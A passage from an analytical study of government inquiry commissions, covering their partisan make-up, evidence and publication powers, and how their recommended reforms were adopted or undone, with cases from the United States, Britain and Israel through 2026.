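The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, shows what can happen when one party appoints more members than the other. Democratic leaders chose six members and Republican leaders four. The panel interviewed more than 700 witnesses. In January 2011 all six Democratic appointees voted for the final report and all four Republican appointees dissented. Three of the Republican appointees signed one dissent, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote his own. In a survey of six congressional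 commissions, published by the legal website Just Security in 2021 with an introduction by Andy Wright, Wallison calls the commission's outcome a "foregone conclusion" and blames the way it was set up.

Tama's theory explains why a report that splits on party lines is less useful to legislators. As Hastedt summarises it in the roundtable with Holsti and colleagues, a successful commission supplies a focal point, an option that people who need to agree can settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Legislators who would each have written a different bill can accept the commission's version, but after a 6–4 report each party has its own version to defend. Erik Dahl, another reviewer, makes a similar comparison between the two inquiries into the September 2001 attacks. Some members of the congressional Joint Inquiry dissented harshly and its proposals attracted little public support,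 whereas the 9/11 Commission, with five members from each party, was unanimous.

However, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission is a poor test of the theory. Congress asked it to investigate the causes of the crisis, including 22 specific factors, but not to make recommendations. The main reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, six months before the commission's report. The report would have been too late to influence the law even if all ten commissioners had agreed.

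The Moynihan Commission, which studied government secrecy in the 1990s, had subpoena power. Democrats appointed eight of its 12 members and Republicans four, a more lopsided division than in 2009. Its members still issued a unanimous report in 1997, which the press praised. According to the survey that Wright introduced, the report failed to gain traction in Congress and the White House largely ignored it. A panel with an uneven partisan split can therefore agree, but its agreement may achieve little when no crisis is pressing the government to act.

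A dispute about appointments can also stop a commission from being created. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the first Democratic proposal for a commission gave Democrats more seats. Democrats then accepted an even split, with shared control of subpoenas, and the House passed the bill in May by 252 votes to 175. Republicans blocked it in the Senate. By then many of them did not want an investigation, even by an evenly split panel.

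Party is only one of the interests members may bring. Congress sometimes reserves seats for an industry. Straus cites a commission on fuel tax evasion whose statute required members from fuel distribution and highway construction. The later American commission on AI had members from technology companies, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had serving legislators. On intelligence commissions, the insiders are usually former officials. *President's Commission on Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (2004), by the House Committee on Government Reform minority staff, lists Admiral William Studeman, a former deputy director of the CIA, among the members of Robb-Silberman. Former officials know the files, but they may be judging practices they once approved or colleagues they like.

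Conflict-of-interest rules apply unevenly to commissions. The main American criminal statute on officials' financial interests covers the executive branch but not Congress, and Straus notes that a commission's branch can depend on who appoints most of its members. Two panels with the same task and members could therefore face different rules. Publicity sometimes serves the same purpose as formal rules. Henry Kissinger, Bush's first choice to lead the 9/11 Commission, stepped down in December 2002 rather than disclose his consulting firm's clients.

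### Israel's argument over 7 October

Israel has been unable to agree on who should appoint an inquiry into the worst security failure in its history, the attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023 in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people. Under a 1968 law, the government can create a state commission of inquiry and define its subject, but the president of the Supreme Court chooses the members, and a judge must lead them. The commission can compel witnesses to testify and require people to hand over documents. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the surprise attack of 1973, was a state commission. So was the Kahan Commission, which in 1983 recommended that Ariel Sharon leave his post as defence minister over a massacre in two refugee camps in Beirut.

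Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu at first said an inquiry had to wait until the war was over. Later he and his allies argued that much of the public would not trust a panel chosen by the Supreme Court's president, Isaac Amit. The government had spent much of 2023 trying to reduce the court's power, and the justice minister refused to recognise Amit's election in January 2025. Opponents replied that the government wanted to choose its own investigators. Polls repeatedly found that a large majority of Israelis wanted a state commission, as did many of the bereaved families.

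In November 2025 Israel's cabinet voted to set up an "independent" commission and let a group of ministers set its mandate. In December a bill to let parliament choose the members passed its first vote by 53 to 48. The bill would require 80 of the 120 legislators to approve the panel. If they could not agree, the coalition and the opposition would each name half the members, and if the opposition refused, the speaker, a coalition member, could fill the opposition's seats. Opposition leaders said they would boycott the process and promised a state commission if they won the next election, due by late October 2026.

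On paper, the Israeli bill resembles the even split that worked for the 9/11 Commission. Democrats could have left that panel visibly incomplete by withholding their appointments, but if the Israeli opposition stays away, the coalition could end up choosing every member. This fallback was meant to prevent a boycott from stopping the inquiry, but it also gave the opposition little reason to trust the first two stages.

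In Israel, a government's own appointees have not always protected it. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Ehud Olmert's government picked the Winograd Commission itself instead of setting up a state commission, but gave the panel similar powers. In April 2007 the members accused Olmert of serious failures of judgment. Who appoints a panel seems to matter most for whether people accept a report that clears somebody. If a panel chosen by Netanyahu's coalition blamed only the army and the security service, critics would attribute this to the appointments even if the evidence supported it. Netanyahu's supporters would react the same way if a panel chosen by Amit blamed him.

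The delay also affects reform. The army investigated its failures and published summaries of its findings in early 2025, and several senior officers resigned, but it could not investigate the ministers who had set policy towards Gaza. As with Robb-Silberman, policymakers faced less scrutiny than the people who carried out their orders.

### Powers to obtain secrets

Congress rarely gives its commissions the power to compel evidence. Straus identified 168 congressional commissions created between 1989 and 2020. Twelve of them, about 7%, had subpoena power. One of the 12, meant to investigate fatal accidents in space, had never been formed because no accident had triggered it. Nearly all the commissions could hold hearings. Straus doesn't count how many were entitled to information from federal agencies.

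The 12 statutes differ in who may issue a subpoena and what it may demand. On the Moynihan Commission, any member designated for the purpose could sign one. A commission on gambling could demand documents but not testimony, because some legislators feared that it would turn hearings into a spectacle. For the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a subpoena needed the agreement of the chair and vice chair, or of a majority that included at least one member appointed by the minority party. This kept one party from subpoenaing financial firms on its own, but Congress did not require similar cross-party support for the final report.

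Nobody seems to have tested whether commissions with subpoena power get more of their proposals adopted. Straus and Wolanin found that only two of the 12 commissions with that power described how they had used it, in a final report or on a website. Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who led the 9/11 Commission, have said that the threat of a subpoena is a powerful incentive even when nobody issues one. They are well placed to know, but they are recalling one unusually well-supported commission. The Moynihan Commission also had subpoena power, and its report changed little.

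The Robb-Silberman commission had no subpoena power. In his order, Bush promised it "full and complete access" to relevant information, told department heads to supply that information promptly, and made the attorney general and the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for speeding up security clearances. A president can discipline an agency head who withholds information, which may help a commission more than a slow court case. But the order also let Bush change the commission's security rules at any time and created no right that anyone could enforce in court, so this kind of access depends on the president's continued support for the inquiry.

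The wartime contracting commission had to tell Congress only when it failed to obtain evidence. A later commission on mental health treatment for veterans had to report to Congress every 30 days on how well the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies were cooperating. With regular reports, a department that is slow to answer has to explain itself while the commission is still at work. Such reports could suit secret fields, since commissioners can report that an agency has refused a document without revealing its contents.

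### Who decides what the public may read

Commission members may see everything they ask for and still be unable to publish the evidence for their conclusions. The statute that created the Aspin-Brown Commission dealt with this by requiring a report that was public as far as feasible, with a classified supplement for the president and the intelligence committees. That leaves open who decides what is feasible. The statute for the commission on prison rape let the commission itself release subpoenaed documents if two-thirds of its members agreed. Governments do not normally give intelligence commissions that power, and two British inquiries show how much can depend on who has it.

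In July 2010 David Cameron announced the Detainee Inquiry to examine whether British officials had been complicit in the mistreatment of terrorism suspects held by other countries. He appointed Sir Peter Gibson to chair it. Gibson was a retired judge and, at the time, the commissioner responsible for reviewing some of the intelligence agencies' activities. Campaigners objected that he would be examining a system he was part of. The inquiry had no statutory powers, although the agencies promised to cooperate.

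The terms published a year later gave the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, the final decision on whether the inquiry could publish secret material. Former detainees and their lawyers would not be able to question intelligence officers. In August 2011, ten human rights organisations and lawyers for the detainees announced that they would not take part. Before hearing any witnesses, the inquiry had therefore lost the people whose complaints it was meant to examine.

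Ministers ended the Gibson inquiry in January 2012 because the police had begun to investigate claims that British officers had helped to send two Libyan dissidents and their families to Muammar Gaddafi's prisons. Gibson had received some 20,000 documents, and his report on them, published in December 2013, set out 27 issues for a later inquiry to pursue. The government passed these to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members are parliamentarians cleared to see secret material. In 2018 the committee reported more than 200 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew of or suspected mistreatment. It had stopped its work early because the prime minister, Theresa May, would not let it interview the officers it wanted to hear from.

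Some reform followed anyway. The government replaced its guidance to officers on dealing with detainees abroad, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner checks whether they follow it. The guidance constrains officers' daily work, but ministers wrote it and can change it without a vote in Parliament. In 2019 ministers refused to hold a new judge-led inquiry.

The Iraq Inquiry had the same kind of rule on publication and lasted long enough to contest it. Gordon Brown announced the inquiry in June 2009 and wanted it to meet in private. After protests, its chairman, the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, held most hearings in public. He could not compel anyone to give evidence, but the government let his panel read highly secret papers, including the notes Blair sent to Bush before the invasion.

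Chilcot also wanted to publish the notes, because they showed what Blair had promised and when. In January 2011 the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Gus O'Donnell, refused. Negotiations continued under his successor, and in May 2014 the two sides agreed that the inquiry could publish the gist of the leaders' conversations and some quotations. By January 2015 the government had agreed to release 29 of Blair's notes with a few redactions. They appeared with the report in July 2016, including the one from July 2002 that begins "I will be with you, whatever".

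Declassification delayed the report, but so did its length of 2.6 million words and the need to give everyone Chilcot's panel meant to criticise a chance to reply. If the notes had stayed secret, readers would have had to take the panel's account of Blair's commitments on trust, and his supporters could have disputed it. Chilcot got the notes released because he was patient and because the public would have noticed if he had given up.

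When the Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016, Blair had been out of office for nine years. It answered a question that the Butler and Robb-Silberman inquiries could not examine, but it came too late to influence more than a few decisions. One of its clearer institutional results was a Ministry of Defence handbook that encourages officials to challenge assumptions when planning operations. No law followed requiring a prime minister to disclose intelligence more fully before a war.

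### Damage control and real influence

Kenneth Kitts argued in *Presidential Commissions and National Security* (2006) that presidents use commissions for damage control. A panel of respected figures calms the public, gains time and may keep an investigation away from a hostile Congress. Johnson, in the roundtable with Holsti and colleagues, ranks the book among the few first-rate studies of national security commissions. Kitts examines a small number of cases, beginning with the Roberts Commission, which President Roosevelt appointed days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Roosevelt asked the commission whether army or navy personnel had failed in their duty. It blamed the two commanders in Hawaii, and only later inquiries took up questions about decisions in Washington.

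Tama thinks independence gives commissions influence that their creators did not plan. A president who wants to calm the public has to choose commissioners the public trusts, and those people have reputations to protect. The Tower Commission, which President Reagan appointed in 1986 in response to secret arms sales to Iran, criticised his loose management of his staff.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Kitts mostly explains why presidents appoint commissions and Tama explains what happens next. Robb-Silberman supports both. Bush created it to relieve pressure and gave it a question that did not cover his own conduct, and it then pushed through changes that the FBI had resisted. A president can gain from strong reform of the agencies in such a case, since it supports the claim that the agencies were the problem. The two views would conflict over proposals that restrict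 the president himself. Kitts's account implies that a commission appointed by the president will rarely be in a position to make them, and Robb-Silberman fits that prediction better than it fits Tama's more hopeful one.

The evidence for these claims about design is uneven. Tama's statistical findings on breadth of mandate and the appointing branch are the best supported. His case for unanimity and for lobbying after the report relies more on case studies and interviews. The evidence on party balance, control over publication and subpoena power comes only from comparing a few inquiries that also differed in other ways.

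Much of the remaining evidence is participants' recollections, which tend to favour the participants themselves. Wallison, for example, was on the losing side of the vote he described as a foregone conclusion. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission, is more convincing because he was criticising himself. He told Tama that getting anything through Congress takes sustained lobbying and publicity, and said of that work, "I didn't do it."

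## Following reforms for years after adoption

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission lobbied for its proposals, which Harold Brown regretted not doing. Its members planned from the start how to get the proposals through Congress, and its staff, later working in a successor project, have graded every recommendation annually since 2021. Those grades cover what happened after the two-year point at which Tama stopped counting. The reforms that followed the 9/11 Commission have a longer but patchier record. In both cases, some proposals made progress years after the two-year mark, and others faded after the government adopted them.

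### A commission built around the defence bill

Congress created the Solarium commission in 2018 to propose a strategy for defending the United States against cyberattacks, and it sat from 2019 to 2021. Four of its 14 members were serving legislators, four were executive branch officials and six came from outside government. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, led it. Based on Tama's findings, one would have expected modest results, because no disaster had prompted the commission, its subject was broad and Congress rather than the president had set it up.

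*Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, attributes the commission's success to its working methods. This is an insiders' account, since the foundation, a Washington think tank, houses the successor project and the memo draws on interviews with the commission's members and staff. Suzanne Spaulding, one of the outside members, said that agencies usually see a commission's proposals only when it has finished, then spend months reviewing them. On this commission, the agencies' representatives argued over the proposals while the staff were still drafting them. An adviser thought the representatives took part because they feared Congress would otherwise pass laws they disliked.

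The staff also held more than 300 interviews and attended more than 160 meetings and briefings with industry. Mark Montgomery, the executive director, estimated that 30% of the recommendations came from these contacts. Separate teams then tested rival strategies against imaginary cyberattacks, an exercise modelled on one that President Eisenhower held in 1953 to choose a policy towards the Soviet Union.

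The March 2020 report made 82 recommendations. The staff turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft statute that legislators could put straight into a bill. One of the commissioners, Representative Jim Langevin, chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, and King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, where Montgomery had been policy director. Nine months later, Congress included 22 of the commission's provisions in the next NDAA, one of which created the post of national cyber director.

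The commission was also lucky. The pandemic disrupted ordinary lobbying in 2020, and Montgomery recalled that members looking for something to add to the bill found the commission's drafts ready to use. The parties also had few entrenched positions on cybersecurity. One case can't show how much the drafting contributed compared with the seats on the right committees. A commission on a subject that divides the parties might draft just as well and get nothing enacted.

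### Five grades and one reversal

The same defence act told the commission to review progress every year. After it closed, former staff continued the work as a project called CSC 2.0. Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, the fifth review, use five grades:

- **Implemented:** Congress has passed the measure, the president has issued an order, or someone has taken other definitive action.
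- **Nearing or partial implementation:** a bill or order containing the measure has a clear path to approval, or law or policy already covers part of it.
- **On track:** Congress or the executive is considering the measure, or there are reported signs of progress.
- **Progress limited or delayed:** nobody has rejected the measure, but nobody is known to be acting on it.
- **Significant barriers:** the measure is unlikely to move soon but is ready for use if a crisis creates demand.

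Converted from percentages into numbers of recommendations, the grades for the original 82 are as follows.

| Year | Implemented | Nearing or partial | On track | Limited or delayed | Significant barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 36 | 13 | 4 |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

FDD reports that the government had implemented or partly implemented 58% of Solarium's recommendations within two years, the sum of the two highest grades in 2022. It compares this with Tama's 31% for agenda commissions, but Tama's figure covers only full adoption. Solarium's full-adoption rate was 25 of 82, or 30.5%, almost the same as Tama's figure. With partial adoption included, the rates are 58% for Solarium and 48% for Tama's agenda commissions. Even this comparison slightly favors Solarium, because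 the second-highest grade can include bills that Congress has not yet passed. On the other hand, Tama counted only the most prominent recommendations, while CSC 2.0 counted all of them.

The government had fully implemented 25 of the recommendations after two years and 39, or 48% of the total, after four. By October 2025 the number had fallen to 29, or 35%, which was still higher than at the two-year mark. A count that stopped at two years would have missed both changes, and one that stopped in 2024 would have missed the fall. Ma and Montgomery write that nearly a quarter of the completed items had lost that status, though the net loss of ten is slightly more than a quarter.

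In the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's annual report, only the top grade's share of recommendations fell, and the other four grades' shares grew as recommendations moved down into them. CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* incorrectly reported that the percentages had dropped in every category. The grades don't show whether a reform is advancing or losing ground, so a reform that is losing its staff can get the same grade, "nearing implementation", as a bill about to pass.

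Ma and Montgomery downgraded the recommendation for a State Department cyber bureau to partial implementation, although the law that established the bureau had not changed. The department opened the bureau in April 2022, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Its first head left on the day of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and Trump had not nominated a replacement by October. The department was also losing money and staff for its cyber work.

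A recommendation can therefore earn Ma and Montgomery's top grade when a law passes, before anyone has hired staff, and lose it when the staff leave. For example, they treat the commission's recommendation for a national cyber exercise every two years as implemented because the 2021 defence act requires it, but they don't mention any exercise that has taken place. Most of the grades measure adoption, and they measure implementation only where it has obviously failed.

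On 9 October 2025, less than two weeks before the annual review appeared, an FDD memo claimed that three-quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented", more than twice as many as under the stricter count. The most likely explanation is that FDD added the two highest grades from 2024, which total 79%, and dropped the word "nearing". The annual review contains a similar slip, counting more than three-quarters of 116 recommendations, including those from the commission's later papers, as implemented or nearing implementation. Its own chart puts 79 of the 116, or 68%, in those grades.

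Independent graders might have judged some items differently. Montgomery ran the commission and now helps to grade its results, and King advises the project. They have a reason to grade their own work generously, but they also want Congress to reverse the recent cuts, and their case is stronger if the decline looks steep. Outsiders can check whether a post is empty or a budget has shrunk, but the headline finding depends on decisions to downgrade items, which are matters of judgment. A sixth edition had apparently not appeared by mid-November 2026, so it is unclear whether the decline continued.

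### The 9/11 reforms after two decades

In their last report card, issued in December 2005, the former 9/11 commissioners gave the government an F for failing to publish the intelligence budget. Two years later Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to disclose the total every year, and the first figure came out that autumn. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published on 31 August for the 25th anniversary of the attacks, concludes that disclosure has increased public trust with no observed significant harm to security.

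Congress still funds most national intelligence through the defence appropriations bill. The commissioners had intended the money to go directly through the director, which was one of the recommendation's main purposes, but its rating on the scorecard still rose from failure to success.

In September 2011 Kean and Hamilton, who by then led a group at the Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank, found that the government had implemented 32 of the 41 recommendations to some degree. The nine unfinished ones included those on the intelligence director's authority, the civil liberties board, congressional oversight and a system for recording the fingerprints or faces of foreigners leaving the country. Another of the nine, allocating radio spectrum to the emergency services, became law five months later. National standards for driving licences, which Congress enacted in 2005, took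 effect at airport checkpoints only in May 2025.

Progress on the exit system has been even slower. Congress first asked for an automated record of entries and exits in 1996, and the commission wanted one based on biometric data. The government has since passed laws, raised visa fees and run pilot schemes to build it. According to the House committee, it has not completed biometric exit checks for any kind of border crossing. The obstacles are largely practical, such as photographing drivers who are leaving by road. No secret agency contributed to this delay, which shows that reforms can stall for reasons other than resistance.

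Budget authority is a better example of resistance. In May 2026, the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman reminded the committee that Kean and Hamilton had called the director's role over money and personnel "lamentably ambiguous" in 2011, and said the concern had arguably not gone away. The committee now wants the director to have greater budget authority. Rumsfeld had fought to keep this power in 2004, yet the review lists the creation of the director under "Recommendation Adopted". The national cyber director has the same weakness. He can review agencies' planned cybersecurity spending but can't make them change it.

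In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut her office's staff by 40%, according to Ma and Montgomery. AP's *Gabbard ends intelligence reform task force after less than a year* (2026) reports an intended saving of more than $700 million a year. The Solarium commission had wanted Congress to strengthen a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats, but the plan closed it. The plan also ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run power grids and other essential services.

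The plan also cut back a centre for intelligence on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which two commissions had supported. The 9/11 Commission proposed the centre, Congress created it in 2004, and the Robb-Silberman commission endorsed the idea in 2005. Gabbard's office called the centre redundant and absorbed its work into other units. The committee accepts that the centre was redundant but insists that the agencies keep their expertise in the subject.

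Cuts to the office do not always undo the reform. Several witnesses told the House committee that the office had grown far beyond the few hundred people its founders had in mind, and one wanted a smaller team focused on budgets and coordinating the agencies' work. A smaller office with control over money would be closer to the commission's design than the large one, which lacked that control. Gabbard's plan made the office smaller, but the committee noted concern that the cuts might harm its oversight and coordination.

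Adopted reforms also have to work. In December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. The new counterterrorism centre and the CIA already held information about him, but their staff had not searched all the available databases. A scorecard would have listed the centre as fully implemented at the time. The committee believes the centre has improved since then and that the adopted reforms helped to prevent another attack on the scale of 2001, though it concedes that luck, alert citizens and foreign police forces also played a part.

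Congress's changes to its own oversight have been the least durable. In January 2007 the House created a panel of 13 members to bring the intelligence and spending committees together. It could only advise the subcommittee that controlled the money, and the House disbanded it after four years. Three members of the spending committee now attend the intelligence committee's meetings instead. The Solarium commission asked for a single cybersecurity committee in each house, but Ma and Montgomery found that Congress had no desire to create them.

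### The privacy board's empty seats

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board inside the president's office in December 2004. One member resigned in 2007 over the White House's edits to a report, and Congress rebuilt the board that year as a separate agency. It would have five Senate-confirmed members serving staggered six-year terms.

On paper, this went beyond anything the 9/11 Commission had specified, but the new board had no members until August 2012. Its first full-time chairman took office in May 2013, shortly before Snowden's leaks. The board can't start new investigations or issue reports in its own name without a quorum of three members. It lost its quorum in early 2017 and didn't regain it until October 2018.

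The next gap in the board's quorum was deliberate. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten on 21 January 2025, asking them to resign within two days. Trump dismissed them when they did not. The firings left the board with one Republican member and no quorum, according to Midpage (2025), a legal research site.

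The two men sued and won at first. On 21 May Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Trump needed a good reason to remove them. He wrote that if presidents could dismiss members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). But Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) points out that the statute doesn't expressly stop a president from firing members. Walton inferred the protection from the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts.

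The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his ruling that summer. Bloomberg Law reported that its judges thought Congress had to state any limit on removal explicitly. The court had planned to hear the full appeal in October 2025. It put the appeal on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

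In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided that case by six votes to three, overturning a 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent agencies from dismissal. TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that the president must be able to remove subordinates who exercise his power. Roberts stressed that the trade commission enforces about 80 statutes.

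The privacy board can study secret programmes and publish advice, but it can't enforce reforms or order an agency to stop anything, so its members can argue that they don't exercise the president's power. If that argument succeeds, the board will be independent because it lacks authority. A future commission would then probably have to choose whether an overseer inside the executive branch should have power to enforce rules or protection from dismissal. Presidents can't fire federal judges, so courts can enforce rules and stay independent, which may help explain why the 1978 warrant requirement has lasted so well.

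Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reports that the appeals court heard the case in November. The lawyer for LeBlanc and Felten relied on the changes Congress made in 2007, when it moved the board out of the president's office and deleted the 2004 clause that let members serve at the president's pleasure. This is a good argument about what Congress intended, though Congress could have settled the matter by adding explicit protection against removal.

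Because of the delay, Felten could not return to his seat on the board even if he won now. His term expired in January 2025, and he could stay for at most another year, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. Both were out of office in 2026 when Congress debated section 702, which allows the government to collect foreigners' messages from American companies. The board had studied that power in detail. The statute's authorisation had expired by the end of August, but the House committee notes that the surveillance court had already approved the programme until March 2027.

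### A review board with no statute

The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year with members from government and private companies. The board was meant to investigate major cyberattacks much as safety investigators examine plane crashes, but it could not compel evidence. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

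The board's third report, in April 2024, dealt with Chinese hackers who had read American officials' emails through Microsoft's systems. The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, and a month after the report it announced that it would tie part of its executives' pay to security. The board had no authority to require this, so its advice changed the company's practice through embarrassment and commercial pressure.

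The board then began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American telephone companies. In January 2025, within days of Trump's inauguration, the department dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the board's. This stopped the inquiry without Trump having to revoke Biden's order, and the board never published a report on Salt Typhoon.

In the partisan newsletter *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board*, Puri (2026) blames the dismissals for attacks on American systems in November 2026. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the board investigated attacks after they had happened, and nobody can know whether telephone companies or agencies would have followed advice it never gave. The clearer loss is of facts about the Salt Typhoon attacks. The companies that were penetrated hold most of these facts and have little reason to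 publish an account of their own mistakes.

The outages revived interest in such a body. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents. A statute would keep a future president from abolishing the board by order, but the privacy board's experience suggests that the bill should also specify who can dismiss members and what happens when too few remain.

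### Repeal, defunding, vacancy and disuse

Reforms that rest on an executive order are the easiest to repeal. In the last days of his term, Biden ordered federal contractors to submit evidence that their software was secure. Trump removed that requirement less than five months later. His administration also abolished a nearly two-decade-old advisory council that had given companies a legal framework for discussing threats with the government. Ma and Montgomery report that companies became more cautious about sharing information as a result.

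Defunding a reform leaves the law in place but removes the means to carry it out. In the United States this should require the consent of Congress, which sometimes refuses. When the White House proposed cutting $325 million from the agency that writes federal cybersecurity standards, appropriators in both houses increased the agency's funding instead. The White House also proposed cutting nearly 17% from CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend government and industry against cyberattacks, but the House committee approved a 5% cut.

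The executive can shrink an agency faster than Congress can pass a budget. Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, reports about 1,000 departures from CISA, which the Solarium commission had wanted to strengthen. Democrats, who were in the minority, proposed a bill that would order an assessment of the workforce.

Leaving posts vacant is even easier, since it can require only failing to nominate anyone. An office with a single head can usually carry on under an acting one, as the State Department's cyber bureau did when it continued to represent the United States at the United Nations. But a board that needs a quorum loses all its formal powers at once when too few members remain. Commissions like multi-member boards because they can balance the parties and make it harder for the agency to capture any one person, but needing several members also lets a president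 or a slow Senate disable them by leaving seats empty.

A reform falls into disuse when people stop relying on it or never start, even though it may have legal authority, money and staff. In October 2004 the Senate provided for a spending subcommittee devoted to intelligence, and 22 years later it had not set one up. The 2004 intelligence act let the director form a reserve of former officers for emergencies, and the House committee now recommends looking at the idea again. By law the director is the president's main intelligence adviser, but several people told the committee that this role seems to change hands with each administration, and some presidents have preferred to listen to the head of the CIA.

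Even in a secret field, outsiders can often tell when a reform is undone through orders, budgets or appointments, because these leave public traces. Disuse is harder to detect because it leaves very few. The 9/11 Commission's central complaint was that agencies kept information from one another, and the House committee believes sharing has greatly improved since then. But it also reports that agencies have recently begun giving their own leaders more analysis that other agencies can't see. The committee calls this a worrying trend but gives it two sentences and doesn't name the agencies.

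## Legal rules that give recommendations force

Most recommendations fail if nobody does anything. A president who dislikes one can stay silent, and a committee chairman can leave it off the agenda. A few procedures in American law make inaction less effective. Under default adoption, a panel's proposals take effect unless a named authority blocks them before a deadline. Congress has also let one panel decide individual cases itself, and it has required some officials to give reasons when they respond to recommendations. Such rules are rare. Straus counts a body as a congressional commission only if it is advisory, so his 168 commissions exclude binding panels.

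### Closing bases by default

A military base supports local jobs, so almost any member of Congress will fight to keep one open, even if they think the country has too many. In 1977 Congress required the Defense Department to study and report on each major closure in advance, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, this effectively stopped the department from closing domestic bases of any significant size.

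In 1988 Congress tried another method. *Military Base Closures*, a history of the first four rounds, describes a bipartisan commission whose members the defence secretary chose and whose list Congress had to accept or reject as a whole. The method worked, but critics complained of partisanship in the choice of bases. A 1990 law therefore had the president appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent. With some changes, that law governed rounds in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. A round ran as follows:

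1. The defence secretary drew up a plan of the forces the country would need and an inventory of its bases, then used published criteria to choose which to close or reorganise. For 2005, Congress wrote the criteria into law and ranked military value above savings.
2. The secretary sent the list to the commission, and congressional auditors at the GAO checked the department's data.
3. The commission visited bases and held public hearings, usually over about four months. It could remove bases from the list or add others.
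4. The president either accepted the whole list or returned it to the commission with his objections. If he did not send a list to Congress by the deadline, the round ended.
5. Congress had 45 days to pass a joint resolution rejecting the entire list.
6. If Congress did not pass one, the department had to begin the closures within two years and finish within six.

Members whose districts lost a base could vote against the list and tell their constituents so, knowing that the round would go ahead anyway. Congress has never blocked a list, and in October 2005 the House rejected a resolution of disapproval by 324 votes to 85. The commissioners also changed the Pentagon's proposals. In 2005 they kept open the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, which the department had wanted to close. When Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to save the Philadelphia naval shipyard, the Supreme Court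 held in 1994 that judges could not review the president's decision to accept a list.

The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) reports that the five BRAC rounds designated 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or reorganisation. By 2023 the Defense Department had finished disposing of the land at about 90% of them. Ordinary commissions can expect far fewer of their recommendations to be carried out, even after a disaster.

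The financial results are less certain. By 2020, the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion, about 50% more than the commissions had estimated. The department claims that the closures save $12 billion a year, but the GAO found in 2022 that this estimate was probably no longer valid, and the department admitted that its records were incomplete.

Congress has been reluctant to authorise more base-closure rounds. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the commission's list but promised to keep jobs at two large air force depots, in California and Texas, by bringing in private contractors. Republicans accused him of seeking votes for the 1996 election. According to a National Journal chronology (2017), Congress turned down requests for new rounds in 1998 and 1999 before authorising the 2005 round in December 2001.

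The one-time costs of the 2005 base-closure round rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mostly because of new construction. An assistant defence secretary later acknowledged that the Pentagon had deliberately used the round to renew its buildings, and that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the cost. The Pentagon asked for another round in each of its budget requests for 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time. As of May 2025, the Pentagon had not asked again.

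In 2018 Congress offered a voluntary alternative that let governors propose bases in their states for closure. By April 2019 no governor had done so. Default adoption had overcome legislators' resistance to individual closures, but it could not make them start another round, and losing control in 2005 gave them a reason not to.

### An order that only the president could reverse

The Assassination Records Review Board could order agencies to release secret documents, so it did not have to persuade them to follow its advice. Its final report (Assassination Records Review Board, 1998) claims that no outside group had held this power before. Congress created the board in 1992, after Oliver Stone's film *JFK* renewed suspicion that the government was hiding the truth about President Kennedy's death.

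The act required every federal agency to search for records on the assassination and send them to the National Archives. Agencies had to publish them at once unless they could give the board "clear and convincing evidence" that a particular passage should stay secret. The board's five members, private citizens trained in history, archives or law, then voted to release or postpone the passage. An agency that lost could appeal only to the president, who had to decide personally. The FBI made such appeals in May 1996 over records of its counterintelligence work.

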